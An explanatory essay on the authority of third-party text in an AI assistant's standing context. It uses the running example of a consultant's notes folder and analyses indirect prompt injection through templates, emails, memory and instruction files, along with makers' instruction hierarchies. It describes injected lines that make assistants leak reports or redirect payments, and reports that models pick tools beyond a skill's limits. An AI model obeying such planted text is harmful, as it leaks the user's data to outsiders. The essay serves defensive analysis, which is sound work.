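# Third-party text in a user's standing context: its authority and the risk of prompt injection

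## How other people's words enter the context an assistant always reads

Standing context is text that an AI assistant receives, or can draw on, in every session without the user supplying it again. It includes notes, saved files, custom instructions and memories. People build it up because the assistant otherwise retains nothing from earlier sessions. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, advises users to put in a file whatever they would otherwise have to explain again.

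Third-party text is the part of the standing context written by someone other than the user, the application's developer or the model's maker. Much of what people store includes it, such as project files shared with colleagues, saved emails and meeting transcripts. The amount is growing as assistants connect to other services. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists library files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that ChatGPT's memory can use, depending on the user's plan and region. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced a beta version of a similar feature, which connects Google's assistant Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. The emails in an inbox are mostly written by other people, and some contain instructions.

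### A consultant's folder

Consider a consultant who works alone, with an assistant that reads her notes folder in every session. The assistant can open her files, send email, and prepare invoices and payments. The folder holds, among other things:

- (a) her own rule that the assistant must ask her before it sends an invoice;
- (b) an email from a supplier, asking that all future payments go to a new account;
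- (c) the transcript of a meeting in which a client says to send everyone the full client list;
- (d) a report template that she downloaded, with a line telling the reader to copy every report to an outside address.

Only the invoice rule is clearly hers. The supplier's request may be genuine or fraudulent, and the assistant can't tell which from the wording alone. The client was talking to the people in the meeting and may never have thought about software. The template is harder to classify because she chose it and wants the assistant to follow most of it when laying out reports, but she may not have read the line about the outside address. An assistant that obeyed everything in the folder would leak her reports, while one that treated everything in it only as information would send invoices without asking.

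### One sequence of text, with labels

The software around a model, called the harness, assembles its context, runs its tools and stores its memory. The model receives a folder's contents only as text that the harness has copied into that context. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that chat models, like the simpler models they are built on, continue a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Anything meant to influence the next token has to be in that sequence. The developer's rules, the user's question and the supplier's email all go in together because the model has no separate input for commands.

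Conversation is a format applied to the sequence of text a model reads. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, recount that a model given only a sum might continue with another sum, so early users typed speaker names before each line, as in a play script, to get an answer. Developers later replaced the typed names with role labels, which software inserts into the same sequence as the messages to mark whether each one came from the system, the developer, the user, the assistant or a tool.

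*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, assembles its prompt. The harness builds a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. OpenAI's server turns the list into a prompt. If the model requests a tool, for instance to read a file, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the same prompt and queries the model again. By the time the user gets an answer, the prompt contains the company's rules, her request and the contents of the file, one after another.

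Bolin's order of priority is an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of instruction sources that determines which one prevails when they conflict. Ye and colleagues credit Wallace and colleagues (2024) with the proposal to train models to respect such a ranking explicitly. If the system prompt forbids what the user requests, the model should follow the system prompt. If a tool returns a document containing a command, the model should use the document but not follow the command. Ye and colleagues write that tool outputs "should inform but not command". The makers elaborate on this in different ways in their published rules.

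A role label has only as much force as training gives it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes such training as an attempt to overlay a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that has no such distinction built in. A second weakness, which matters more for a notes folder, is that the label records only the channel through which text arrived. It doesn't record the text's full provenance, meaning who wrote it and how it reached the model. Even a model that followed its labels perfectly would be ranking text by channel, and the same words can arrive through several channels.

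### Four routes to the model

Some harnesses put the user's files directly into the system prompt, the opening block that usually holds the developer's own rules. One is OpenClaw, a personal agent that people can reach through services such as Telegram and Discord. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the harness adds a user profile, a long-term memory file and several other files to the system prompt on every turn. By default, it cuts each file at 12,000 characters and the whole set at 60,000. OpenClaw describes these as files the user can edit. If the consultant's folder were loaded this way, all four items would carry the highest-ranking label, including the line a stranger wrote into the template.

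Standing context can also travel as part of a user message. Claude Code reads a file of standing instructions called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and Anthropic's *Give Claude context* specifies that the text arrives as a user message immediately after the system prompt. Bolin describes a similar arrangement in Codex, where a message with the user role gathers standing instructions from several sources and precedes anything the user types. Any third-party text in these messages reaches the model labeled as the user's. A CLAUDE.md file can also import other files, which can import more, to a depth of four hops, and all of them load at launch. A programmer who imports a project's introductory notes therefore puts the words of whoever wrote them into a message marked as hers.

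A tool can fetch stored text when the model needs it. Claude Code leaves its detailed topic notes on disk until the model opens them, and OpenClaw gives the model two tools for searching and reading daily notes. Such text comes back as tool output, which has the least authority of any label. If the model respects that ranking, it is well protected against the template's stray line, but the invoice rule also loses authority because it now looks like outside data. The same file can also reach the model by different routes. When a user resets an OpenClaw session, the harness can place recent daily notes directly in the first turn, with no tool call. Claude Code removes certain hidden comments from CLAUDE.md before loading it, but the model can still see them if it opens the file with its reading tool, so a hidden line could reach the model through the tool even though it was removed from the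 loaded copy.

Finally, the harness can condense stored text into persistent memory, the notes that an assistant writes for itself and reads again in later sessions. Claude Code keeps such notes by default and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index, whichever comes first, into every session. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process in ChatGPT that synthesises a memory state for new conversations from many others, without the user having to ask. Condensing can remove the record of who said something. A named client's suggestion in a transcript could become a note that the full client list goes to everyone, with no mention of the client who suggested it. How the note gets back into context depends on the harness. OpenClaw, for example, puts its long-term memory file in the system prompt.

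### Informing and directing

Authority is a text's standing to direct the model, which is separate from its value as information. The supplier's email is useful evidence that someone with access to the supplier's address wants the payments moved, and a good assistant will mention it if the consultant asks what is new with that supplier. But the email has no authority to change the account on her next payment. The transcript is likewise information about what the client said.

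The template is harder to classify because the consultant did give it authority over headings, order and tone. As far as anyone can tell from the folder, that authority doesn't extend to who receives the reports. Because a text can have authority over some subjects and not others, a single rank for the whole file will be wrong for part of it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, make the same distinction for sellers, arguing that permission to publish content about a product does not imply authority to direct the agent that reads it. In their experiments, a provider could write only the content attached to its own product. That content mixed product information with general directions to favour the product, connect it with what the agent knew about the user, and offer follow-up help with it. GPT-5 played the assistant and six models played users, with 144 test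 episodes per condition for each pairing. Compared with neutral content, the directions raised the share of episodes in which the simulated user authorised the product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. The provider falsified no product facts and gained no extra permissions, and the user saw only what looked like advice. Simulated users may, however, be easier to persuade than real ones.

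### Indirect prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that someone places in content a model reads while working for someone else, to change what the model does. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead leave instructions on a page or in a document for the model to retrieve, email them to someone whose assistant processes incoming mail, or trick a user into pasting them in. Instructions could get into a user's notes folder by any of these routes.

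They tested the idea on mock applications built on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for search, email, contacts and memory, and on two real products, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. These demonstrations covered particular scenarios and did not measure how often such attacks succeed. In most of them, the model followed the injected instruction for the rest of the conversation. At the time, Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed a known prompt for evading its rules, but it accepted such prompts from a web page. Code completion was more resistant, as the injections worked in small examples but lost much of their effect in larger programs.

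The demonstration closest to standing context used a GPT-4 chat application with a simple store as its long-term memory. In one session, an injection made the model save part of the attack to the store. After the researchers reset the model, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then the injected behaviour returned. That behaviour was only a pirate accent, and the user had to ask for the memory. Products that load memory automatically don't require this request, and later experiments on memory have examined how far the problem extends.

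By this definition, the client's remark in the transcript is not an injection, because the client was not trying to change what a model does. The supplier's email could be an ordinary fraud aimed at a person, or an honest notice. An assistant that acted on the client's remark would still send out the client list, just as it would if an attacker had written the remark. Detecting attackers would therefore leave part of the consultant's problem unsolved.

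### What has to happen before harm is done

For an injection in standing context to work, four things have to happen:

1. Someone or something stores the text.
2. The harness loads it.
3. The model treats it as an instruction.
4. The assistant has the power to act on it.

The consultant saved the template herself, so no one had to break in to put it there. If the folder goes into the system prompt or a user message, the template loads automatically. If the model has to fetch the template with a tool, it will do so whenever she asks for a report, which is when the line about the outside address applies.

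Whether the model then takes that line as an instruction depends partly on its label and partly on how it sounds. Ye and colleagues studied 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, all using commands injected through a tool. They measured how strongly the model's internal activity represented each command as the user's speech. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group where this representation was weakest and 70% in the group where it was strongest.

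The power to act usually means tools, and the consultant's assistant can send email. But people also rely on the answers of an assistant with no tools, and Greshake and colleagues count influence on the user as one of the ways an injection can take effect. For example, an assistant that cannot make payments could put the supplier's new account number in a payment summary, and the consultant could then make the transfer herself. The NCSC calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy". It holds powers on someone's behalf, and an outsider can manipulate it into using them for the outsider's benefit.

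### How this differs from a web page read once

A hostile web page also works only if the model follows its instructions, but it can usually take effect only in the session in which the assistant opens it. Stored text can take effect in any session that loads it. Suppose the template's line had a 2% chance of causing a leak in any one session. If sessions were independent, the chance of at least one leak over fifty sessions would be 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. Real sessions are not independent, because the same model tends to respond to the same line in the same way, so the true figure could be a good deal lower. It would still be well above 2% if the user's requests varied enough.

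Removing stored text also takes longer than closing a page. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and Google warns that deleting an email from a connected account may take days to affect Gemini.

Stored text also sits beside the user's own words. When a harness fetches a web page, it has the page's address and can mark the result as tool output. Claude Code, by contrast, joins all the standing instruction files it finds into one context. No file overrides another, and Anthropic cautions that the model may choose arbitrarily between conflicting rules. Claude Code's command for drafting a project's CLAUDE.md file also reads configuration files left there for other coding tools and incorporates the relevant parts, so a stranger's rule can reappear, reworded, in a file the user thinks of as her own.

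The user also seems to have vouched for a saved file, which nobody does for a search result. People save instructions largely because they want an assistant to follow them, so it isn't foolish for a model to give a saved file some extra credit. But saving a file is weak evidence of having read it. The first time a Claude Code project imports files from outside, the user sees a dialog that lists them and can refuse, but she can also approve them without reading them. The consultant downloaded the template because she wanted the layout, and she would very likely have approved it for the same reason.

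## The view that authority depends on who wrote the text

The consultant would very likely have approved the template without reading it. On one view of authority, that approval should count for little, because only the model's maker, the application's developer and the user have the authority to direct the assistant. The assistant should therefore treat text written by anyone else, such as a supplier, a client or the template's unknown designer, only as information, wherever the consultant keeps it.

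### The case for the view

People store things for many reasons other than agreeing with them. The consultant might keep a rude letter as evidence in a dispute, or a draft contract because she rejected it and wants a record of its terms. A human assistant who found these in a filing cabinet wouldn't carry out the instructions in them. An instruction binds the assistant because the employer gave it or said to follow it, and the employer does neither by filing a letter.

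If storing text gave it authority, anyone who could get text into the store would gain some control over the assistant. If the assistant reads the user's inbox, anyone who knows the user's email address could add text to the store. Basing authority on who wrote the text prevents this without requiring the assistant to detect bad intent. The assistant treats the client's remark in the transcript and a line planted by an attacker the same way, because neither author has authority to instruct it.

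A text also has the same author whichever route it takes to the model. If its authority depended on the route, that authority would be hard to defend as anything but an accident of how someone built the harness.

The view also places few limits on the user, at least in principle. The assistant can still summarise the supplier's email, check it against earlier invoices and warn the consultant about it. If she wants the assistant to follow another person's text, she can tell it to, and it then acts on her authority.

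### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI (2025) builds this view into the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The rules and examples in this part come from the version of 27 October 2025, which OpenAI has since revised. They describe an aim, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully meet it. The Spec has six levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

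1. Root: rules in the Spec itself that no message can override.
2. System: OpenAI's rules that can vary with the product or with the user's characteristics, such as age.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override. A request to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, overrides the default against swearing.
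6. No Authority: the assistant's own messages, tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside any other message.

To work out what to follow, the model first collects all the instructions in the Spec and in the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages. Each instruction takes the authority level of the section or message that contains it. The model then drops any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like a mistake.

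By default, text with No Authority is not a candidate instruction. This covers text in quotation marks or in data formats such as JSON and XML, along with file attachments, images and tool outputs. The model must treat any instructions in them as information. The first version of the Model Spec had a rule with almost the same wording, under a simpler ranking of platform, developer, user and tool, as quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

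Low-ranking text also can't gain authority through argument. OpenAI tells the model not to let such text influence how it interprets higher-level principles, whether the text contains orders, moral appeals or reasoning. Even if the template included a long explanation of why outside copies were in the consultant's interest, the line would have no more authority.

### Lending authority to someone else's text

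Without exceptions, the rule would stop the assistant from following a document's instructions even when someone asked it to. OpenAI therefore allows a higher-level instruction to delegate authority to text that has none of its own.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told a customer service assistant that it may not give free shipping. The developer also supplies the customer's communication preferences in quotation marks, and tells the assistant to follow them on style but ignore anything that would affect substance. The preferences include instructions to end every reply with a set phrase of thanks and to grant whatever shipping discount the customer requests. In the correct reply, the assistant refuses free shipping and includes the phrase. OpenAI also marks a reply without the phrase as a violation. The consultant's template needs this kind of partial authority.

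Users can also delegate without saying so. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 revision clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. The standard case is a coding assistant, which a user expects to follow a project's instruction files. For instructions in tool outputs generally, the Spec directs the model to:

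- ignore those clearly unrelated to the task;
- follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk;
- ask about those that might be intended but could have serious side effects;
- otherwise act on its best guess, and state the assumption prominently in the final answer.

The model should also consider how much the user knows about the text and controls it. OpenAI suggests giving more trust to an instruction file in the current project than to a stray text file in a downloads folder, and none to a random web page. Location matters here because it is often the best clue to who wrote the text.

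### Asking when the author is unclear

When it is unclear where an instruction came from, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards asking the user before it does anything that could have bad consequences. In one example, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for help with an email summarising it for colleagues. The article is not in quotation marks, so nothing shows where the user's own words stop, and the pasted text ends with a request to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward any results to an outside address. In the approved reply, the assistant drafts the summary, points out the odd request and asks whether the user meant it or copied it by accident. It sends nothing unless the user asks again.

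In another example, the user explicitly delegates authority by telling the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki. But an attacker has altered the page, which now mixes ordinary policy with directions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. The assistant should report these directions, explain why they look wrong and wait for confirmation, because the user's permission applied only to the page as the user believed it to be. This limit is important for standing context because months can pass between someone approving a file and an assistant acting on it.

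Both examples are easy, though. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many examples in the latest version have overdetermined answers and teach the model little about difficult cases. The complaint also applies to these older examples. Almost anyone would stop at a request for social security numbers. The line in the consultant's template is harder to judge because people do send copies of reports to accountants and archiving services.

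### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026 because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models should be able to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The company reorganised the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions, found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". He also notes that manipulation by third parties is now one of three main categories of risk. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had mentioned it only as one way a model might come to pursue the wrong goal.

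The Model Spec's largest addition for standing context is a section on using context carefully. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as explaining how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. According to Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should not use context merely because it is available, and should weigh its usefulness against the risk that it is out of date or misread. The model should also not store a one-time request as a lasting preference unless the user presents it as one. It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction at the same level or above.

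One of the new examples closely resembles the supplier's email. Cornelißen describes an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks before paying when the bank details have changed.

OpenAI also moved the principle that the model should control and communicate its side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he relays an assessment by the AI model Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. The change would matter more if a model mistook a third party's text for the user's, because the model could then treat a stored line granting general permission to act without asking as the user's override.

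### Anthropic's more judgement-based wording

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models names three principals from whom Claude takes instructions: Anthropic, operators that build products on Claude, and users. Documents, search results and tool results are classed separately as conversational inputs, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information to weigh. In Anthropic's example, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude should not follow them directly, but should take their presence into account when deciding how to act on its principals' guidance.

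OpenAI and Anthropic start from the same view but sort text differently. OpenAI relies heavily on form, so a developer who puts a customer's message in a marked block knows in advance that the message has no authority of its own. Anthropic sorts by what the content is, so a document that the user supplies is a conversational input with or without quotation marks. This works better for an article pasted without quotation marks, because the model doesn't have to treat it as if it were quoted, but the model still has to recognize that part of the message is an article.

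Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the contrast has probably widened. The contrast looks smaller on third-party text, because OpenAI also asks for common sense and careful judgement when a tool output contains an instruction that the user might want followed. Where the formatting is right, OpenAI's rule is easier for developers to predict and leaves an attacker less room for argument. Anthropic's wording works better for formats that nobody planned for, but it leaves more to the model's judgement, which attackers try to sway through injection.

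### The consultant's four items

She wrote the rule about invoices herself, which should make it the simplest case. But if the harness fetches it with a tool, it has No Authority under OpenAI's ranking, and under Anthropic's it is an instruction inside a document. Both approaches can still reach the right result. OpenAI's model can treat the rule as clearly intended and low in risk, and Claude can treat it as good evidence of what its user wants. The rule is also safer to accept because it only makes the assistant more cautious. A note allowing the assistant to send small invoices without asking would be riskier to accept on the same evidence, because a forged permission does more damage than a forged request to check first.

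The supplier's email has no authority under either approach. The assistant should tell the consultant about the new account and keep the existing payment details until she confirms the change.

The client's remark also has no authority unless someone delegates it. If the consultant asks the assistant to carry out the action points from the meeting, she gives the transcript some authority, and sending everyone the client list could be read as an action point. By OpenAI's test, the assistant should ask her first, because she might have meant to include it and the disclosure would be hard to undo. Under Anthropic's wording, the remark is only evidence of what she wants done, which also suggests asking.

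When she asks for a report in the template's format, she gives the template authority over the layout but not over who receives the report. An assistant could reasonably ignore the line about the outside address and mention it afterwards, or ask her about it before sending anything. Sending a copy to that address without telling her would be wrong under both documents.

### Where authorship gives no clear answer

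These results depend on the model knowing whose words it is reading. Read literally, OpenAI's ranking gives an instruction in unquoted text the same authority as the message that contains it, so a paragraph pasted into a user's message carries the user's authority. The definition of the user role makes this worse, because it covers both what end users type and other data that someone wants to give the model. OpenAI asks the model to try its best to infer where outside text begins and ends, and to treat that text as if it were in quotation marks. The model therefore has to guess the author partly from how the words sound. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that this is a weak point, because models can mistake injected commands for the user's speech.

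The same problem arises on a larger scale when a harness copies a notes folder, unquoted, into a high-ranking message. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted data in marked blocks, which would keep a stranger's line from gaining that message's authority. But the harness would need a way to identify the untrusted files. If it marks the entire folder as untrusted, the user's own invoice rule loses its authority along with the stranger's line in the template.

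Many files also have no single author. The consultant may have rewritten half of the template and drafted a set of minutes with a client. She may also have adopted a good rule that she copied from a colleague. The colleague wrote that rule, but it would be odd to deny that it has the consultant's authority. People often adopt each other's words, as a client does by signing a contract that a lawyer drafted.

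Supporters of the view can accept this by holding that authority depends on who adopts an instruction, and that writing it is only the usual sign of adopting it. This seems right, but it shifts the disagreement to what counts as adopting a text. Saving a file can't be enough, because then the template's stray line would become hers too. Requiring her to approve every sentence would be safe, but few people would do it.

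Neither OpenAI's 2025 rule on untrusted data nor Anthropic's passage on conversational inputs settles the status of a notes folder, which is more personal than a downloads folder but less deliberate than a file of standing instructions. The 2026 section on context helps with preferences that a model infers from old conversations. It is less clear how the section applies to a rule that the user wrote herself and left in a folder, because the rule is worded as an explicit instruction but reaches the model as stored context.

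### What it costs to ask

One way to handle unclear cases is to ask the user. When she is at her desk, a good question takes her a few seconds to answer. The assistant should identify the passage, say where it came from and explain what would happen if it followed the passage, much as it does in the approved reply to the pasted article.

When the assistant works unattended, by contrast, the delay caused by a question depends largely on how the harness handles it. Suppose the consultant leaves the assistant to prepare and send 30 reports overnight, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of raising a question. If any question stops the whole run, she has only about a 4% chance (0.9<sup>30</sup>) of finding every report finished in the morning. If a question holds up only its own report, she can expect about 27 finished reports and three waiting for an answer.

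The assistant can ask some questions before the work starts. OpenAI wants the user and the assistant to agree on a clear scope of autonomy, covering the goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop for approval. In its example of a London business trip, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before it books anything. The consultant could similarly tell her assistant to save every report as a draft and send nothing until morning. Then the template's line couldn't do any harm overnight, even if the assistant misjudged it.

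A scope won't settle every case. If the supplier's email arrives overnight and a payment is due, the assistant can hold the payment and risk a late fee, or pay the old account and risk that the supplier has closed it. Holding the payment is usually the less harmful mistake, because the user can still pay in the morning, but a late fee is a real cost if the email turns out to be genuine.

Frequent questions also tire users. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could get them into the habit of approving everything. A consultant whose assistant asked about every request in every saved email would soon stop reading the questions, including the one about the bank account. She could avoid many of these questions by keeping her own rules where nobody else can write.

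## The view that authority depends on where the user keeps the text

Keeping her own rules in a separate file helps the consultant only if the assistant gives that file more weight than the rest of her folder. Many coding assistants already do this for certain files, whoever wrote them. The view behind this design is that a user who sets up a file as instructions gives it her authority, so the assistant should treat its contents as her instructions.

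The view covers only the places that a user has set aside for instructions. The supplier's email gains no authority from being stored with her other correspondence, so the fact that people file letters they disagree with does not count against the view.

### Why people expect these files to count

Firms have style guides, and accountants send their clients lists of what an invoice must show. Most people who use these documents didn't write them, but they still expect a new employee who is given one to follow it.

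Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as the briefing a user would give a capable new teammate on their first morning, and advises teams to commit the file to their shared repository. Before long, most people who rely on the file will have written little of it. If Claude followed only the lines its current user had typed, everyone on the team would have to retype the same rules.

OpenAI's *Codex Manual* gives similar advice about AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that several companies' coding assistants read. It recommends the file for a team's engineering conventions and prohibitions. If AGENTS.md refers to the team's review checklist, Codex can follow the checklist when it reviews code. Users can also have Codex follow a template for planning long tasks. The consultant wants much the same from her report template, a good design by someone else that she can use without rewriting.

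Location is also easier to check than authorship. The harness can identify which file it loaded, while a model often has to guess the author. Users can also check which files were loaded. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes a command that lists the instruction files loaded in Claude Code, and Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files* describes one that displays the full text of those loaded in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant.

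The view also gives a practical way to tell when someone has adopted another person's words. The consultant copies a colleague's rule into her instruction file, but she wouldn't put a letter there if she merely wanted to keep it. OpenAI accepts part of this argument when it gives a project's instruction files some implicit authority.

### How instruction files reach the model

Custom instructions are the user's standing preferences for all her work. In coding assistants they are usually in a file in her home directory, such as a personal CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Project instruction files are in the project's folder, so everyone who works on the project gets them. In Claude Code, a company's IT department can also install an instruction file on company machines, and individual users can't exclude it. A model can therefore receive standing instructions from the user, her colleagues and her employer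 in the same session.

Codex finds project instruction files by name. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that it searches from the project's top folder down to the one where the user is working, takes at most one instruction file from each folder, and by default stops adding files when their total size reaches 32 kilobytes. If a team keeps its rules in a file called TEAM_GUIDE.md, the user can add that name to a list in her settings. After a restart, Codex treats the file as instructions, although its text has not changed. Because the list contains only file names, a TEAM_GUIDE.md in a stranger's project would also be treated as instructions.

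Coding assistants differ in the authority they give these files. According to *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code gives CLAUDE.md the same level of authority as the user, as Codex does for AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI does for GEMINI.md. The paper also reports that Qwen Code gives QWEN.md a higher level than the user, as Kimi Code and OpenCode do for AGENTS.md.

The makers' documentation confirms most of this. Claude Code and Codex send the files in user messages. Qwen documents that Qwen Code joins its context files, marks where each came from, and includes them in the system prompt. If a user replaces the built-in system prompt, Qwen Code adds the files after the replacement. Moonshot AI's *Customization and References* calls the AGENTS.md file in a project's top folder a "project-level system prompt" for Kimi Code, and its *Agents and Subagents* lists the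 merged AGENTS.md text among the variables that fill in the system prompt. Google says that Gemini CLI sends its files with every prompt, but does not say at what level. According to Google's *Customize the agent using AGENTS.md files*, the agent in Android Studio similarly puts the files at the beginning of every prompt.

The same AGENTS.md file can therefore have the user's authority in Codex and more than that in Kimi Code. The location view supports only the Codex arrangement, because a user can't give a file more authority than she has. If the file ranked above her, a model that applied the ranking strictly would follow a colleague's old rule over her latest message.

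The case is different when the user deliberately chooses a higher level for her own words. Codex has a setting for this, and Bolin explains that the harness sends the setting's contents in a message with the developer role. Claude Code has a command-line option that adds text to the system prompt, but the user has to include the option each time she starts the program.

A skill is a package of instructions for one kind of task, which a user can write herself or get from someone else. Claude Code loads a skill when the user invokes it or when Claude judges it relevant to her request. According to He and colleagues, the skill's main text then has the user's level of authority, while its metadata, such as a short description, has a higher one. Moonshot AI likewise puts the list of loaded skills in Kimi Code's system prompt. This is practical, since a model can't choose a skill it doesn't know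 about, but it gives a few words from whoever wrote a downloaded skill more authority than the user's own.

### Writing, adopting and storing a text

A text may be in the consultant's files because she wrote it, adopted it after reading it, or stored it unread. Writing a rule is usually good evidence that she wants it followed, though she may have decided against it and never deleted the draft. Adopting a text gives it her authority for the purpose she had in mind. Storing one unread shows only that she wanted to keep it.

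The user wrote the invoice rule and still wants it followed, but if she keeps it in a notes folder, the assistant may receive it as tool output. On the location view, she should move it to her personal instruction file so that it has at least her own authority in every session. The assistant might still not follow it there. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context that Claude tries to follow and recommends other mechanisms for anything that must always happen.

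The supplier's email arrived without any decision by the consultant. She may have read it, but that doesn't mean she agreed to the request. If she then writes the new account number into her instruction file, she has adopted the change, and the assistant has her authority to use that account. The email could still be fraudulent, but then the fraudster has deceived the consultant herself, and a rule about which texts have authority can't prevent that. The assistant should still mention any signs of fraud it notices.

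She heard the client's remark about the client list at the meeting, and her recording software may have saved the transcript automatically. Neither event shows that she agreed to send the list. If she copies some of the meeting's action points into a task list for the assistant, she adopts those points.

### What she adopted with the template

The consultant adopted the template's layout, but the same file contains a line about the outside address that she never read. If she imports the template into her instruction file so that every report follows it, the model receives that line as her own instruction.

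A supporter of the location view could reply that the consultant accepted the whole file, as people accept contracts they haven't fully read. But the main reason to hold someone to an unread contract is that the other party relies on the signature, and nobody relies on the consultant's acceptance of a template. The template's designer loses nothing if her assistant skips a line, while she could lose a client if it sends confidential reports to a stranger.

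Requiring her to have read every line would be too strict. The template may also include instructions to number the tables and put the date in the header. She may not have read those lines either, but she would be annoyed if the assistant ignored them or stopped to ask about each one, since she chose a template partly to avoid thinking about such things. It seems reasonable to give an unread line her authority if it serves the purpose she took the file for, as numbering the tables does. An instruction to send the reports to someone else doesn't serve that purpose, and few people would expect to find one in a layout template.

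The file's location is not enough to apply this test. Suppose her accountant had sent her the template, and the address in it was the accountant's. Copying the reports there might then be part of an arrangement between them, and the assistant should ask her about it. This file would have the same location and label as the downloaded one, but the two would differ in who wrote them and why she saved them. Authorship is therefore still useful evidence of what she meant to adopt.

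Partial adoption also requires the model to respect a file's purpose, which models often fail to do with skills. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a skill's full document and a list of available tools, and asked them to choose tools for 1,543 ordinary requests about email, online shopping and files, none of which contained an attack. Depending on the model, between 44% and 61% of the choices went beyond the smallest low-privilege set of tools that would do the job within the skill's limits. The measure is strict, because a single surplus tool counts as a failure. The models also only named tools and didn't use them. The results still suggest that a user who adopts a skill for a narrow purpose can't count on the model to keep to it.

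### Files that change after the user adopts them

The consultant adopts a file as it stands on a particular day. If she shares it, colleagues can add lines later, and a synced folder can bring their edits to her computer without her doing anything. Claude Code rereads the main project file after it condenses a long conversation, so an edit can take effect partway through a session. The harness labels new lines the same way as the lines she read, so her authority extends to words she never saw. This matters because, as He and colleagues found, models that declined a request in a file often carried it out when the harness presented it as coming from the user.

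A shared file can take precedence over a user's private one. Claude Code gives a project's rules higher priority than personal rules, and Codex and Kimi Code also let project instructions override global ones. This makes sense for conventions. If a project indents its code with tabs, that rule should override a programmer's personal preference for spaces.

It works badly for permissions. Suppose the consultant keeps her invoice rule in her personal file, and a client's shared project file contains a rule to send invoices as soon as they are ready. These products would give the client's rule priority over hers. A better arrangement would let a shared file add restrictions but not remove the ones she set herself.

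Some instruction files also load when the user only wants the assistant to read something nearby. When Claude reads a file in a subfolder, Claude Code loads any CLAUDE.md file there, and Gemini CLI looks for GEMINI.md files when a tool opens a folder. If the consultant asked for a summary of the documents in a client's shared folder, the client's instruction file could load along with them, even though she meant the folder only as information.

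### Other people's projects

The makers know that people open projects written by strangers, and take different precautions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's approval dialog for imports from outside the working folder is meant to protect users from files that other people commit to a shared project. Claude Code normally skips the dialog for imports in the user's personal instruction files, because Anthropic assumes that the user wrote those files. So trust based on location still depends on an assumption about who wrote the text. That assumption would be wrong if the consultant pasted the downloaded template into her personal file. Anthropic is stricter in desktop sessions of Cowork, another of its products, where a personal file can't import anything from outside the session's working folder.

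Other products ask the user whether she trusts the folder. IBM's *Workspace trust* says that the company's coding assistant, Bob, doesn't read AGENTS.md or a project's custom rules in an untrusted folder. Qoder's command-line assistant also loads a project's AGENTS.md only in trusted workspaces. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists settings, rules and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) among the things Codex ignores in an untrusted project, but it doesn't list AGENTS.md.

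Folder trust is off by default in Gemini CLI. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, a user who turns it on sees a dialog the first time she runs the program in a folder. The dialog lists any custom commands, hooks, skills and certain other items found there, and warns about dangerous settings. The listed categories do not include GEMINI.md files, so a user could approve a folder without seeing the instructions in it. According to Mondoo's security advisory *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, Gemini CLI used to trust folders without asking in automated runs, and now requires explicit trust before it loads their configuration.

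Gemini CLI asks only once whether to trust a given folder, and a user can trust a parent folder together with everything under it. If the consultant trusted the folder where she keeps her clients' projects, her decision would also cover a project that a new client shared with her next year.

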